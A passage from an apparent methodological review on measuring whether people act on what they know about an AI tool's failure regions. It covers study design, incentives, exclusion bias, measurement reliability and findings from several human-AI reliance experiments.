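Where possible, the researcher should keep failures about as common as they are in real use and run more trials. If that would take too long, she can add failure cases and tell participants she has done so. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, note that artificial tasks give researchers more control but may produce results that don't carry over to real applications.

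The photographs outside the region need as much care. If they all show a large animal against an empty background, a user who distrusts every cluttered photograph will make the same decisions as one who knows that the AI fails on hidden animals. The first user's region contrast will then overstate how well she has targeted her caution. A study can avoid this by adding near misses, such as an animal in full view surrounded by tall grass, and reporting switching on them separately.

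Some failure regions are also easy to guess. A user may suspect that an AI has trouble with hidden animals because she does. If unbriefed people are already careful in that region, the briefing will make little difference, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that people ignore it. The researcher can prevent this by first testing the photographs on unbriefed people, who should be unable to name the region and should accept wrong advice about equally often inside and outside it.

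Anthis and colleagues propose varying how noticeable the error pattern is. In their experiment, the tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and they expect people could notice both patterns about equally well. They suggest tying errors to something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels, or scattering them at random. They also suggest telling some participants about the pattern.

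### When errors on one task change reliance on another

The region contrast uses switching outside the failure region as a baseline for switching inside it. But seeing the AI fail on hidden animals may also change how much the user relies on it for other animals.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this kind of spillover with 611 people. Participants predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. A hint made one crop much easier to predict. Participants then studied 20 example rounds and practised for ten rounds, seeing how accurate they and the AI were on each crop. In the ten rounds that counted, they made their own predictions and chose for each crop whether to use the AI's prediction instead, without seeing it.

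For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it was just as good on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors gave the second group no reason to treat the AI's predictions for the easy crop differently, yet this group delegated that crop less often. The share delegated was 35% rather than 46% when the crops' water needs varied slightly at random in every round, and 41% rather than 52% when random variation was rare but large.

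In the version with rare variation, participants' reliance changed, but the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change their estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop or their confidence in its predictions for that crop relative to their own. This resembles a gap between knowledge and reliance, although Erlei and colleagues asked about beliefs only after the task, and a non-significant result can't rule out a small change.

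Errors on one crop can also increase reliance on the AI for another. In the version with rare variation, participants delegated the hard crop 71% of the time when the AI was good at both crops and 82% of the time when it made systematic errors on the easy one. With slight variation in every round, the shares were 78% and 73%, which did not differ significantly.

Spillover could therefore make the region contrast too small or too large. The remedy is to add a comparison group whose AI gets 90% of every kind of photograph right. If people whose AI fails on hidden animals switch less on animals in full view than the comparison group does, the failures have spilled over. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that their two crops were similar, which may have encouraged participants to judge the AI's ability as a whole. The same could easily happen with two kinds of animal photograph.

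### Feedback and stated accuracy

If the user sees the correct species after every photograph, she can learn the failure region during the task. A quiz given beforehand then no longer measures what she knows when she makes her later decisions. The study may also find good reliance among people who ignored the briefing but learned from the feedback to avoid the AI's errors. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave feedback after every image and think it helped their participants learn when to rely on the AI.

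To test whether people act on what they already know, the researcher should give feedback only during practice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw the correct answers to three practice tasks before starting the 50 that counted. Anthis and colleagues withheld the results of participants' attempts until the end of the study so that participants couldn't learn from those results.

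Practice can contradict the briefing. Suppose the researcher tells participants that the AI gets 30% of hidden animals right, then shows them three photographs of hidden animals, chosen at random. The AI will be right on at least two of the three for about 22% of participants, who may reasonably doubt what they were told. If they then rely on the AI for hidden animals, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they ignored the briefing. She can prevent this by choosing ten practice photographs and making sure the AI gets exactly three right. But these would also reveal the region to anyone who isn't supposed to know about it, so it may be better to let people practise without the AI.

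The user's view of her own ability can also change during the task, and belief-implied reliance depends on that view. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) gave real-time feedback to only some participants. In a later stage, participants worked independently again, which let the researchers check whether the AI's stated confidence had a lasting effect on people's confidence in themselves. A study of the gap can check for such changes by asking users to estimate their own accuracy before and after the task.

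### Paying participants

Payment can give people a reason to reveal how much they value an AI's help, as in the bids that Anthis and colleagues collected. Participants named the most they would pay for a chance at the $0.50 reward, and the computer then drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and used the tool.

This encourages honest bids because the bid determines whether a participant buys, but not how much she pays. Suppose she thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes using it worth $0.30 to her. If she bids $0.40 and the price is $0.35, she overpays by five cents. If she bids $0.20 and the price is $0.25, she misses an expected gain of five cents.

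Dividing the average bids by $0.50 gives implied chances of success of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the examples these participants saw. A 40-point fall in its observed success rate lowered the implied chance by only 12 points.

That doesn't prove that participants failed to act on their beliefs. They had to write the tool's instructions themselves when bidding, so they may have bid less because they doubted their own skill or wanted to avoid the effort. People who dislike risk also bid less. To compute a gap, the researcher would have to ask participants how likely they were to succeed on each task. Before each bid, participants did estimate how many attempts they would need, or say that they thought the tool couldn't do the task at all. Their answers are useful information about their beliefs, but giving them may have influenced the bids.

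The type of error had no significant effect on bids, which averaged $0.23 when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and $0.25 when it had failed on hard ones. The type of error did affect how participants' ratings of AI's usefulness changed over the study. Anthis and colleagues suggest that beliefs may have changed without affecting what people would pay. But participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", which measure general attitudes more than knowledge of this tool's errors.

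Paying participants for both their beliefs and their decisions can by itself create a gap between the two. Suppose a user earns 10 cents for correctly predicting whether the AI is right about a photograph and 10 cents for identifying the animal. If she predicts that the AI is wrong and then takes its answer anyway, she earns 10 cents whatever happens. A cautious participant might do this just to guarantee some money, but to the researcher she would appear to be ignoring her own prediction. Economists call this *hedging*. Blanco and colleagues (2010) found no significant hedging in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but they suspected that participants had trouble spotting the opportunity.

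Drawing one prediction or one decision at random at the end, and paying only for that, keeps a participant from using one payment to insure against losing the other. Erlei and colleagues similarly paid for one randomly chosen round of the ten that counted, so each round could determine the whole bonus.

Participants may also try to do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Someone who has just heard about the AI's weak spot may override it there to please the researcher, which would hide a gap. Someone who thinks the study is meant to promote AI may accept more advice than usual. Paying for correct answers gives participants a reason to focus on accuracy instead. It also helps to give unbriefed participants a neutral text of the same length, to say that either answer may be right, and to ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about.

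### Excluding participants

Comprehension checks help confirm that participants understand the task and the payment, and researchers often exclude people who fail them. Erlei and colleagues admitted only people who answered four such questions correctly within three attempts. They did this before assigning anyone to a group and excluded nobody afterwards, so the check could not make the groups differ.

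A screening check can still change whom the results describe. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues required participants to identify four of five distorted images correctly without the AI, with two chances to pass. This excluded people who clicked at random, but also people who were bad at the task and might have needed the AI most. Their finding that participants relied on the AI nearly optimally therefore applies only to those who passed.

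Excluding people who fail a quiz on the failure region causes a more serious problem, because the briefing affects who passes. Suppose telling people about the region has no effect on switching, and each group of 100 contains the following people.

| Type of person | Number | Switch fraction on hidden animals |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the quiz with or without the briefing | 20 | 40% |
| Passes only with the briefing | 60 | 70% |
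| Fails either way | 20 | 80% |

The average switch fraction is 66% in both groups. But if the researcher keeps only participants who pass the quiz, the briefed group averages about 63% and the unbriefed group 40%. The briefing then appears to have increased switching by 23 points, although it had no effect on switching. The remedy is to keep everyone in the main comparison and use quiz scores to describe the participants.

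### A recommended order of procedure

For the wildlife task, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. **Test the photographs.** Show them to people who know nothing about the failure region. Check that the region is hard to guess and that people working alone do about equally well inside and outside it. Add near misses.
2. **Explain the task and the payment.** Check that participants understand both, without mentioning where the AI fails, and admit only those who pass.
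3. **Let participants practise without the AI.** Include hidden and visible animals and reveal the correct answers, so that people have some basis for judging their own accuracy.
4. **Assign the four groups at random.** Give everyone the AI's overall accuracy on the photographs in the task. Tell half of the participants about the failure region and the AI's accuracy inside and outside it, and give the rest a neutral text of the same length.
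5. **Quiz half of each group.** Ask for the AI's weak spots in an open question, then for a written rule, and then for the AI's accuracy and the user's own in each region. Give the other participants an unrelated activity that takes as long.
6. **Run the two-stage task without feedback.** Mix the photographs in random order and ask for a confidence rating after each first answer. If there are enough participants, add a one-stage group and a group whose AI has no failure region.
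7. **Quiz everyone after the task.** For those who took the quiz earlier, a change in their answers shows what they may have learned during the task. Leave trust questionnaires and the question about the study's purpose until last.
8. **Pay for one randomly chosen answer.** Announce this rule at the start, and draw from the predictions, probability estimates and final decisions together.
9. **Analyse everyone in their assigned group.** Compute individual gaps for those who took the quiz first, and compare their switching with that of people who didn't to estimate how much the quiz changed it.

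## Checking whether the gap comes from weak or mismatched measures

A study can follow all these steps and still report a gap that doesn't exist. A sceptic could say that the user in the wildlife-camera example has a single, fairly weak piece of knowledge about partly hidden animals, which shows up in an easy quiz but not in a demanding task, so she isn't ignoring anything she knows. Even if people's knowledge and decisions matched perfectly, a few quiz questions and seven disagreements per person might be too little data to show it.

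### The sugar factory

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people who do something well but can't explain how. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simulated systems on a computer and then answer written questions about them. One system was a sugar factory. In each round, the player chose how many workers to employ and tried to reach a target output. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it:

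new output = 2 × workers − previous output,

with workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. After an output of 5,000 tons, 700 workers produce 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, or 9,000 tons. In about two thirds of rounds, the program also moved the result up or down by 1,000 tons at random. The rule is hard to spot because the same workforce produces different amounts depending on the round before.

Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Explaining a system to them improved their answers but not their control, like a briefing that raises quiz scores without changing decisions. Control did improve when people received the explanation and also had to think aloud, although thinking aloud had no effect by itself.

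Some researchers took such results as evidence of two separate learning systems, one conscious and one unconscious. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, disagreed. They accepted that what people do and what they can report often come apart, but argued that this is weak evidence for separate systems unless a study meets two criteria:

- *Information criterion*: the test of knowledge asks for the same information that drives the behaviour.
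- *Sensitivity criterion*: the test picks up all of the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the behaviour does.

The sugar factory task may not meet the first requirement. Someone who has memorised that 700 workers is a good choice after 5,000 tons, along with a few dozen similar pairs, can run the factory well without being able to answer a question about the general rule. Someone who has heard the rule can answer the question but hasn't learned the pairs, and both people may be fully conscious of what they know.

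An older experiment shows how easily a researcher can ask about the wrong thing. In the 1950s, experimenters asked people to say any words that came to mind and murmured approval after each plural noun. People began to say more plurals but couldn't report the pattern. Dulany showed in 1961 that they were following a different idea, that approval came from staying in the same category. A person who said "rubies" after "emeralds" to stay in the same category also happened to produce another plural.

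Buchner and colleagues offer another explanation for the sugar factory results, which is that good players spend most rounds near the target and so meet fewer of the situations that the questions cover. Among 38 students, those who saw a wider variety of situations in the second half of the task hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). In a second experiment, however, students whose target kept changing saw more situations than the others but answered fewer questions correctly, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

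The same thing could happen with an AI if users see results only for the cases they delegate. A user who soon stops delegating cases with hidden animals gets no more evidence about how well the AI handles them. She may estimate its accuracy less well than someone who kept delegating and losing, even though she makes better decisions.

### Applying both criteria to an AI quiz

A quiz on hidden animals meets the information criterion only if users' beliefs about hidden animals guide their decisions. If most of the hidden animals are in dark photographs, a user who has noticed only that the AI is bad at dark photographs will fail the quiz but still override the AI on the right photographs. Another user may pass the quiz but not know whether a fox with one leg behind a fern counts as partly hidden, which she has to decide during the task.

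With an AI, the sensitivity criterion has to be reversed. The worry in the sugar factory task was that the questions missed knowledge that people's performance revealed, but here it is usually that users' decisions don't reveal knowledge that the quiz detected. Shanks and St. John cite work by Nelson (1978) showing that recognition tests detect memories that free recall misses, but not the reverse. A quiz with "partly hidden animals" among its options reminds the user, whereas in the task she sees a fox behind a fern and has to make the connection herself. A weak memory could be enough to answer the quiz but not to make that connection.

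Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests alike in everything except the instructions. In the wildlife task, all users could give a first answer and see the AI's answer. One group would then give a final answer, and another would say which of the two answers is more likely to be right, for the same payment. Suppose that in disagreements over hidden animals, the group judging the answers favours its own 75% of the time, while the group giving final answers keeps its own only 30% of the time. Missing reminders can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same screen. If the two rates were about equal, the sceptic would have a good case that users were acting on what they believed at that moment, even if they had answered differently on the quiz.

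Using separate groups avoids reactivity, which can be large. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment in which people learned which pictures went together. A test afterwards suggested that they were aware of 18% of the pairings, compared with 77% when people had also answered questions during the learning.

They also suggest having each participant instruct a partner. In an AI study, a user would write advice for someone who has never seen the AI, and that person would then do the task. If partners override the AI on hidden animals more often than the users who advised them, the advice contained enough to act on, but the users didn't act on it. Partners differ in skill, so the researcher needs many pairs.

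Even if the sceptic is right, the finding matters to an employer. Staff who can name the AI's weak spot in training but accept its errors at work are making costly mistakes, whether they ignore what they know or fail to recall it. The remedy depends on the reason, since an on-screen reminder might help those who fail to recall the weak spot but do little for those who ignore it.

### Matching the question to the behaviour

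Social psychologists had a related problem when they tried to predict behaviour from attitudes. Armitage and Christian describe a study by Corey (1937) that used an established and reliable attitude scale but found a correlation of only 0.02 with behaviour. One possible reason is that researchers often asked about something general, such as religion, but measured something specific, such as going to church.

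Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, reviewed this research and described attitudes and behaviours by four elements: target, action, context and time. They found that attitudes and behaviours were strongly related only when at least the target and the action matched closely. The table applies the elements to the wildlife task.

| Element | A general trust question | The behaviour in the study |
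|---|---|---|
| Target | AI systems | This AI, on partly hidden animals |
| Action | Trusting | Taking its answer instead of one's own |
| Context | Unspecified | A two-stage task that pays for right answers |
| Time | Unspecified | The next 40 photographs |

A general trust score can therefore be unrelated to switching even if every user is consistent. The question "How often is this AI right about partly hidden animals?" matches the target. Adding the same question about the user's own accuracy also covers the choice between the two answers. "How often will you take this AI's answer when you disagree about a hidden animal?" matches the behaviour in every respect, but it goes too far because it measures the user's prediction of her own behaviour, which could be accurate even if she knew nothing about the AI's errors.

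Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found a mismatch between trust and reliance that could have come from specificity, from noise or from both. Participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged the same tweets again with an AI's help. Among people who used the most accurate AI, those who saw no explanations rated their trust higher than those who saw faithful explanations (3.0 against 2.7). Yet the group without explanations changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 6% of the possible cases, compared with 36% for the group with faithful explanations.

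Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that how people act may really differ from what they report. But their questionnaire had 19 items, some about automated systems in general, while their behavioural measure covered only one specific kind of error. The AI was right 97% of the time, so each person had at most one chance to make that error, and each group had only about 30 people. They themselves call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

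### Saying is easier than doing

The best-known mismatch between words and behaviour comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere. In the 1930s he visited over 200 American hotels and restaurants with a Chinese couple, and all but one served them. When he wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, nearly all that replied said they would not. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that later writers misread this as a conflict between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere's own concern was that questionnaires may not measure people's real tendency to act.

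The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a different answer in 1963. Refusing a guest is easier by letter than in person, so a hotelkeeper with a moderate prejudice will refuse Chinese guests by letter but accept them at the desk. He would be inconsistent only if he did the harder thing and not the easier one, by welcoming them in his letter and then turning them away in person.

Naming the AI's weak spot in a quiz is easier than rejecting a confident answer about a particular fox. Suppose 100 users divide as follows.

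| | Overrides the AI on most hidden animals | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Names the weak spot | 30 | 50 |
| Does not name it | 2 | 18 |

Eighty users pass the quiz and 32 override the AI. On Campbell's view, the 50 who pass the quiz but don't override the AI are consistent, because overriding is harder. Only the two who override the AI without passing the quiz need a special explanation. Comparing only the totals would make this look like a large failure to act on knowledge.

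But the small number in that cell is weak support for his view. If quiz answers and overriding were unrelated, 32% of the 20 users who failed the quiz, or about six people, would still override the AI. In a study of this size, it is hard to distinguish six from the two observed. A better check is to change how hard the measures are to pass. For example, the researcher could replace the quiz with a harder one, such as sorting new photographs that include near misses, and see whether the difference shrinks.

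Campbell's argument also has less force against the knowledge-reliance gap than against a comparison of pass rates. A user who gives the AI a 30% chance of being right and herself a 70% chance has judged her own answer more likely to be correct, and in a two-stage task she saves no effort by switching. If she switches anyway, something other than effort must make it harder to act on her estimate than to state it. One such cause could be reluctance to contradict an AI that sounds confident, and identifying these causes is part of the purpose of studying the gap.

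### How noise hides a relationship

Many studies look for a gap by correlating quiz scores with reliance. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation, so researchers need to know how noisy both measures are before they take a weak correlation as evidence that knowledge makes little difference to what people do.

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. Suppose users switch in 50% of disagreements over hidden animals on average, and their true tendencies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Each user has only seven disagreements, so luck adds variance too. For a user who switches with probability *p*, it adds *p*(1 − *p*)/7. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) across these users is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so luck adds 0.21/7 = 0.03. Then

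reliability = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.03) = 0.57.

More than two fifths of the differences between users' switch fractions are luck.

Measures of knowledge can be less reliable. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, report a reliability of 0.41 for a two-item check on whether participants had taken in a briefing about an AI. Those items were self-ratings, but a five-question test of general AI knowledge in the same study had a reliability of only 0.38.

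If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation that a researcher can expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

With reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.41, a perfect relationship between knowledge and switching would appear as a correlation of about 0.48, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. The table shows the effect of using more reliable measures.

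| Disagreements per user | Reliability of switch fraction | Perfect correlation appears as (quiz reliability 0.41) | Perfect correlation appears as (quiz reliability 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Raising the quiz's reliability from 0.41 to 0.80 brings the observed correlation closer to the true one than increasing the number of disagreements from seven to 50 does, and it probably costs less. A researcher can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Poor reliability estimates make the result inaccurate and can push it above 1, so a report should also give the uncorrected correlation.

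The region contrast is even noisier, because it subtracts one uncertain fraction from another. With 11 disagreements outside the region and the same assumptions, luck adds another 0.21/11 = 0.019 to the variance. If users' true contrasts also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 0.04 ÷ 0.089, or 0.45.

Weak correlations of this kind are common well beyond AI. In 2020, Dang, King and Inzlicht gave two reasons why questionnaires and behavioural tasks meant to measure the same trait, such as self-control, agree so poorly. Many behavioural measures have low reliability, and the two kinds of measure call for different responses. On a questionnaire, people report how they usually behave across many situations, while a task records what they do in one artificial situation.

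A strong effect can even cause low reliability. If the interface leads nearly everyone to over-rely to a similar degree, users hardly differ. When the standard deviation across users is 10 points instead of 20, with the same average of 50%, the reliability of the switch fraction falls from 0.57 to 0.23. The switch fraction could then correlate only weakly with other measures, even though over-reliance is widespread.

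Random variation in users' decisions is a poor explanation for a large average gap, though, because it averages out across many users. If 200 people whose beliefs imply no switching switch 71% of the time, random variation can't be the reason. Errors in stated beliefs are a bigger problem, because when a user rates the AI and herself about equally, a small error in either rating can reverse what her beliefs imply. The researcher can check for this by recomputing the gap only for users whose two ratings differ by at least 20 points.

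### Users who passed against users who failed

Another common analysis compares the decisions of users who passed the quiz with those of users who failed. This comparison is observational, because researchers don't assign users to pass or fail. Attentive users are more likely to pass, and they may also examine the photographs more carefully.

Suppose that 100 users are attentive and 100 are careless, and that knowing the failure region doesn't affect anyone's decisions. Of the attentive users, 90 pass, and each of the 100 switches in 30% of disagreements over hidden animals. Of the careless users, 40 pass, and each of the 100 switches in 70%. The 130 users who pass therefore switch in 42% of these disagreements on average, and the 70 who fail switch in 64%. This 22-point difference makes knowledge seem to reduce switching, even though it comes entirely from attentive users being more likely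 to pass and less likely to switch.

The error can also make a real effect of knowledge look smaller than it is, or hide it entirely. Users who doubt their own eyesight may study the briefing closely and pass the quiz, but still switch often because of that doubt. Adjusting for age, education or time spent on the task helps only as far as those variables capture attention and self-doubt.

Randomising who is told about the failure region solves this problem, because attentive and careless people then end up in both groups in similar numbers. Comparing everyone who was told with everyone who wasn't gives the effect of *telling* people, which is what an employer needs to know when deciding whether to run a briefing.

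The effect of *knowing* takes one more step. Suppose the briefing raises the share of users who know the region from 20% to 80% and lowers average switching from 66% to 54%. If it works only by giving people this knowledge, the 12-point drop comes entirely from the 60% of users who learned something, so

effect of knowing = −12 points ÷ 0.60 = −20 points.

Economists call the random assignment an *instrument* for knowledge. The calculation requires that the briefing changes knowledge substantially, makes nobody forget what they already knew, and affects switching only through knowledge of the region. The last assumption is the doubtful one here, because the briefing could also make users more cautious in general or create a demand effect.

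A partial check is to look at how often users switch when the animal is in full view. The briefing says the AI is strong on these cases, so if the briefing makes users reject more of the AI's advice on them, the −20 points are probably not the effect of knowledge alone. Lucky guesses on the quiz also distort the result, because they narrow the difference in pass rates and make the effect of knowing look larger.

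### Analysing single decisions

Reducing each user to one switch fraction hides differences between photographs. Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. If the AI calls a half-hidden jackal a fox, nearly everyone may accept it, and one such photograph can shift the results for the whole failure region.

Adding participants doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only a few photographs. Suppose the share of users who switch varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten photographs of hidden animals, the choice of photographs alone gives the region's average a standard error of 20/√10, or about six points, whether 50 people take part or 5,000. With 40 photographs, it falls to about three. In the study by Ventura and colleagues, how well participants' trust matched the AI's performance varied more with the set of cases they saw than with the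 briefing.

A *mixed-effects model* treats every disagreement as a separate observation and allows for both users and photographs:

log-odds of switching = baseline + told + hidden + (told × hidden) + user + photograph.

The user term represents a person's general readiness to take advice, and the photograph term represents how tempting the AI's answer to a given photograph is. The model treats both as random draws from larger populations, so its conclusions apply to new users and new photographs. Without the photograph term, the model would treat 200 people who judged the same ten animals as if each had judged different ones, and its margins of error could be far too small.

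The key term is told × hidden, which shows whether telling people about the region reduces switching more on hidden animals than on the rest. The model should also let the effect of hidden animals vary by user and the effect of the briefing vary by photograph, since a briefing might help with branches but not with tall grass. Researchers can add each quiz answer to the same model and estimate the correlation between knowledge and switching while accounting for noise in both. This requires a lot of data, and seven disagreements per user will still leave a wide margin of error.

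### When "no significant effect" means "no effect"

Studies of the gap often conclude that users learned about the AI's errors but didn't change their decisions. Suppose a briefing lowers switching on hidden animals by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14-point drop to a 6-point rise. The result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a 14-point drop, which would make the briefing well worth running.

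Research on unconscious memory has had the same problem. Reber (2013) attributes much of the field's long controversy to having to define such memory by an absence, such as a lack of awareness, which nobody can prove. Berry and Broadbent's finding that explanations didn't improve control is also a claim about an absence, and a larger experiment might have found a small improvement.

Some researchers make the same mistake when they look for a match. Ventura and colleagues counted users' trust as overlapping with a measure of the AI's performance whenever the two did not differ significantly. By that standard, a smaller, noisier study would show more overlap.

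Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that an effect is too small to matter, though nobody can show that it is exactly zero. The test has three steps.

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest effect that would matter. In the running example, each avoided switch on a hidden animal saves 4/7 of a right answer on average. A 10-point drop over seven disagreements avoids 0.7 of a switch, which saves 0.4 of a right answer. If anything less isn't worth the cost of a briefing, the margin is 10 points in either direction.
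2. Test separately whether the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more and a rise of 10 points or more.
3. Conclude that the effect is negligible only if they rule out both. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

In the example, the 90% interval runs from a 12-point drop to a 4-point rise. The study is inconclusive because this interval extends past the 10-point margin. If a study with half the standard error also found a 4-point drop, its 90% interval would run from an 8-point drop to about zero. The researcher could then say that the briefing changed switching by less than 10 points.

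To show that knowledge improved and behaviour didn't, a study has to rule out a change in switching large enough to matter. A significant rise in quiz scores and a non-significant change in switching are not enough. The study should also report how much switching would have fallen if the briefed users had acted on their new beliefs, because a 4-point drop is most of the expected change if those beliefs imply a 5-point drop but very little of it if they imply a 60-point drop.

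## What studies of knowledge and reliance have found

Very few experiments have measured both what users know about an AI's errors and how those users rely on it. More often, researchers tell users where the AI fails and then measure only their decisions or only their ratings of the AI. None of the studies below reports users' estimates of both the AI's accuracy and their own, inside and outside a failure region, so none provides enough data to calculate the full knowledge-reliance gap. Some still report enough to show how much of their knowledge users apply in their decisions.

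### Accurate rules and poor delegation

The 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues tested both knowledge and reliance. Its 150 participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages, from which the researchers had deleted a sentence to make some answers hard to work out. For each question, participants could mark an answer in the text or press a button to let the AI answer. The AI was simulated. Its 11 topics included plants, soccer and politics, and it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

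One group of 50 participants had nine lessons, each on a different topic. In each lesson, a participant answered a question, learned whether she and the AI were right, and saw two more examples and a list of words typical of the topic. She then wrote a rule, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." After the lessons, participants took a test of 15 questions, of which the AI would get seven right and eight wrong. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. They had to decide whether to use the AI's answer before seeing it, so they had to judge from what they knew about the AI.

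The researchers rated the rules without seeing anyone's test results. They judged that 25 of the 50 participants had described the topics correctly. Another 14 had written rules that were too broad, too narrow or about something else, such as the form of the question, and 11 had written nothing relevant. The table compares the 25 who wrote accurate rules with the other 25. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

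| | Accurate rules | Inaccurate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Score on questions they gave to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Share of questions they gave to the AI | 53.3% | 58.9% |

The AI would have scored 46.7 if it had answered every question. Participants with accurate rules had identified most of the topics on which it was always right, so they should have scored far higher on the questions they gave it. They scored only 53.4 on those questions (95% confidence interval 46.7 to 60.1), which is barely compatible with handing over questions regardless of topic.

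These scores allow a rough estimate of how often participants relied on the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants with accurate rules gave the AI about eight of the 15 questions. If its right answers scored 100 and its wrong ones 0, a score of 53.4 means that it got about 4.3 of those eight right. They therefore handed over about 61% of the seven questions that the AI would get right (4.3 ÷ 7) and 47% of the eight it would get wrong (3.7 ÷ 8), a difference of 14 percentage points. For participants with inaccurate rules, the same calculation gives 63% and 55%, a difference of eight points. Someone who knew which topics the AI would get right and always acted on that knowledge would have a difference of 100 points.

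The 25 averaged 62.8, far below the roughly 86 they would have averaged if they had given the AI exactly the seven questions it could answer and still scored 73.9 on the other eight. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, since they may have given the AI the questions they found hardest.

Forgetting explains little of this, because participants' own rules stayed on the screen beside each question. The two topics without a lesson also explain little. On the nine topics with lessons, the whole group of 50 scored 51.4 on the questions they gave to the AI, almost the same as their 50.7 on all topics. Effort may explain more, because pressing the button took less work than reading the passage. Some participants may also have pressed it because they had no idea of the answer, although a guess could do no worse than an AI that was always wrong on the topic. Mozannar and colleagues did not measure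 how well people did alone, so nobody can check whether participants thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

Attentive people are more likely to write good rules, so the nine-point difference in overall scores is weaker evidence of what accurate rules achieve than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. A second group of 50, assigned at random, had simpler lessons and then took the test on the same screen. The fuller lessons raised the share of people who wrote accurate rules from 28% (14 of 50) to 50%. But the two groups scored 50.7 and 48.1 on the questions they gave to the AI, a difference well within the margin of error. The group with the fuller lessons scored higher on the questions they answered themselves, 67.6 against 56.9.

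The last 50 participants had no lessons and scored 57.6 overall, against 58.2 for the group with the fuller lessons. This is poor evidence that lessons don't work, because the untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. They could reject an answer that looked wrong, or press the button to submit an answer they had already found themselves. Every group had either lessons or a view of the AI's answers before deciding, so the experiment can't show how much lessons changed delegation compared with no lessons.

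### Telling users where the AI fails

Other researchers have told people about a system's limits without testing what they understood. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driver-assistance system on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car approached an object that the system would not avoid. Neither explicit instructions about the system's limits nor reminders to watch the road prevented 21 of the drivers (28%) from crashing while looking at the object. The crashes are clear evidence of over-reliance, but they don't show what each driver believed about the system, since a person can hear an instruction without understanding that it applies to the object ahead.

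Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, displayed the warning beside each case it concerned, so users didn't have to remember or recognise the kinds of cases where the AI tended to fail. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw both its answers and descriptions of its weak spots. Participants in the last group might read that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of case, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

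Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI's answers were prepared in advance so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right but did badly on two other groups of five cases. The table shows whether adding the descriptions to the AI's answers made participants more accurate on those two groups.

| Task | Failure group | AI's accuracy | Significant gain from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | 40% | No |
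| Hotel reviews | More than three exclamation marks | 20% | No |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | 40% | No |
| Satellite images | Meadows and golf courses | 20% | No |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren | 40% | No |
| Birds | Two kinds of woodpecker | 20% | Yes |

People who worked without the AI also identified the woodpeckers better than people who saw its answers without the description. Part of the improvement on woodpeckers therefore seems to have come from the description helping participants avoid errors that the AI had introduced.

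The result for hotel reviews is more puzzling. Each review is either genuine or fake, so someone who knows that an AI is right only 20% of the time can choose the opposite of each answer and be right 80% of the time. People working alone got 56% of all reviews right. If participants had believed the description and reversed the AI's answers on reviews with many exclamation marks, their accuracy on those reviews would probably have risen enough for the study to detect. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong.

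Participants may also have needed practice. In the review task, those who saw descriptions did no better at the start than those who saw only the AI's answers, but their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or roughly 18 points from the first to the last.

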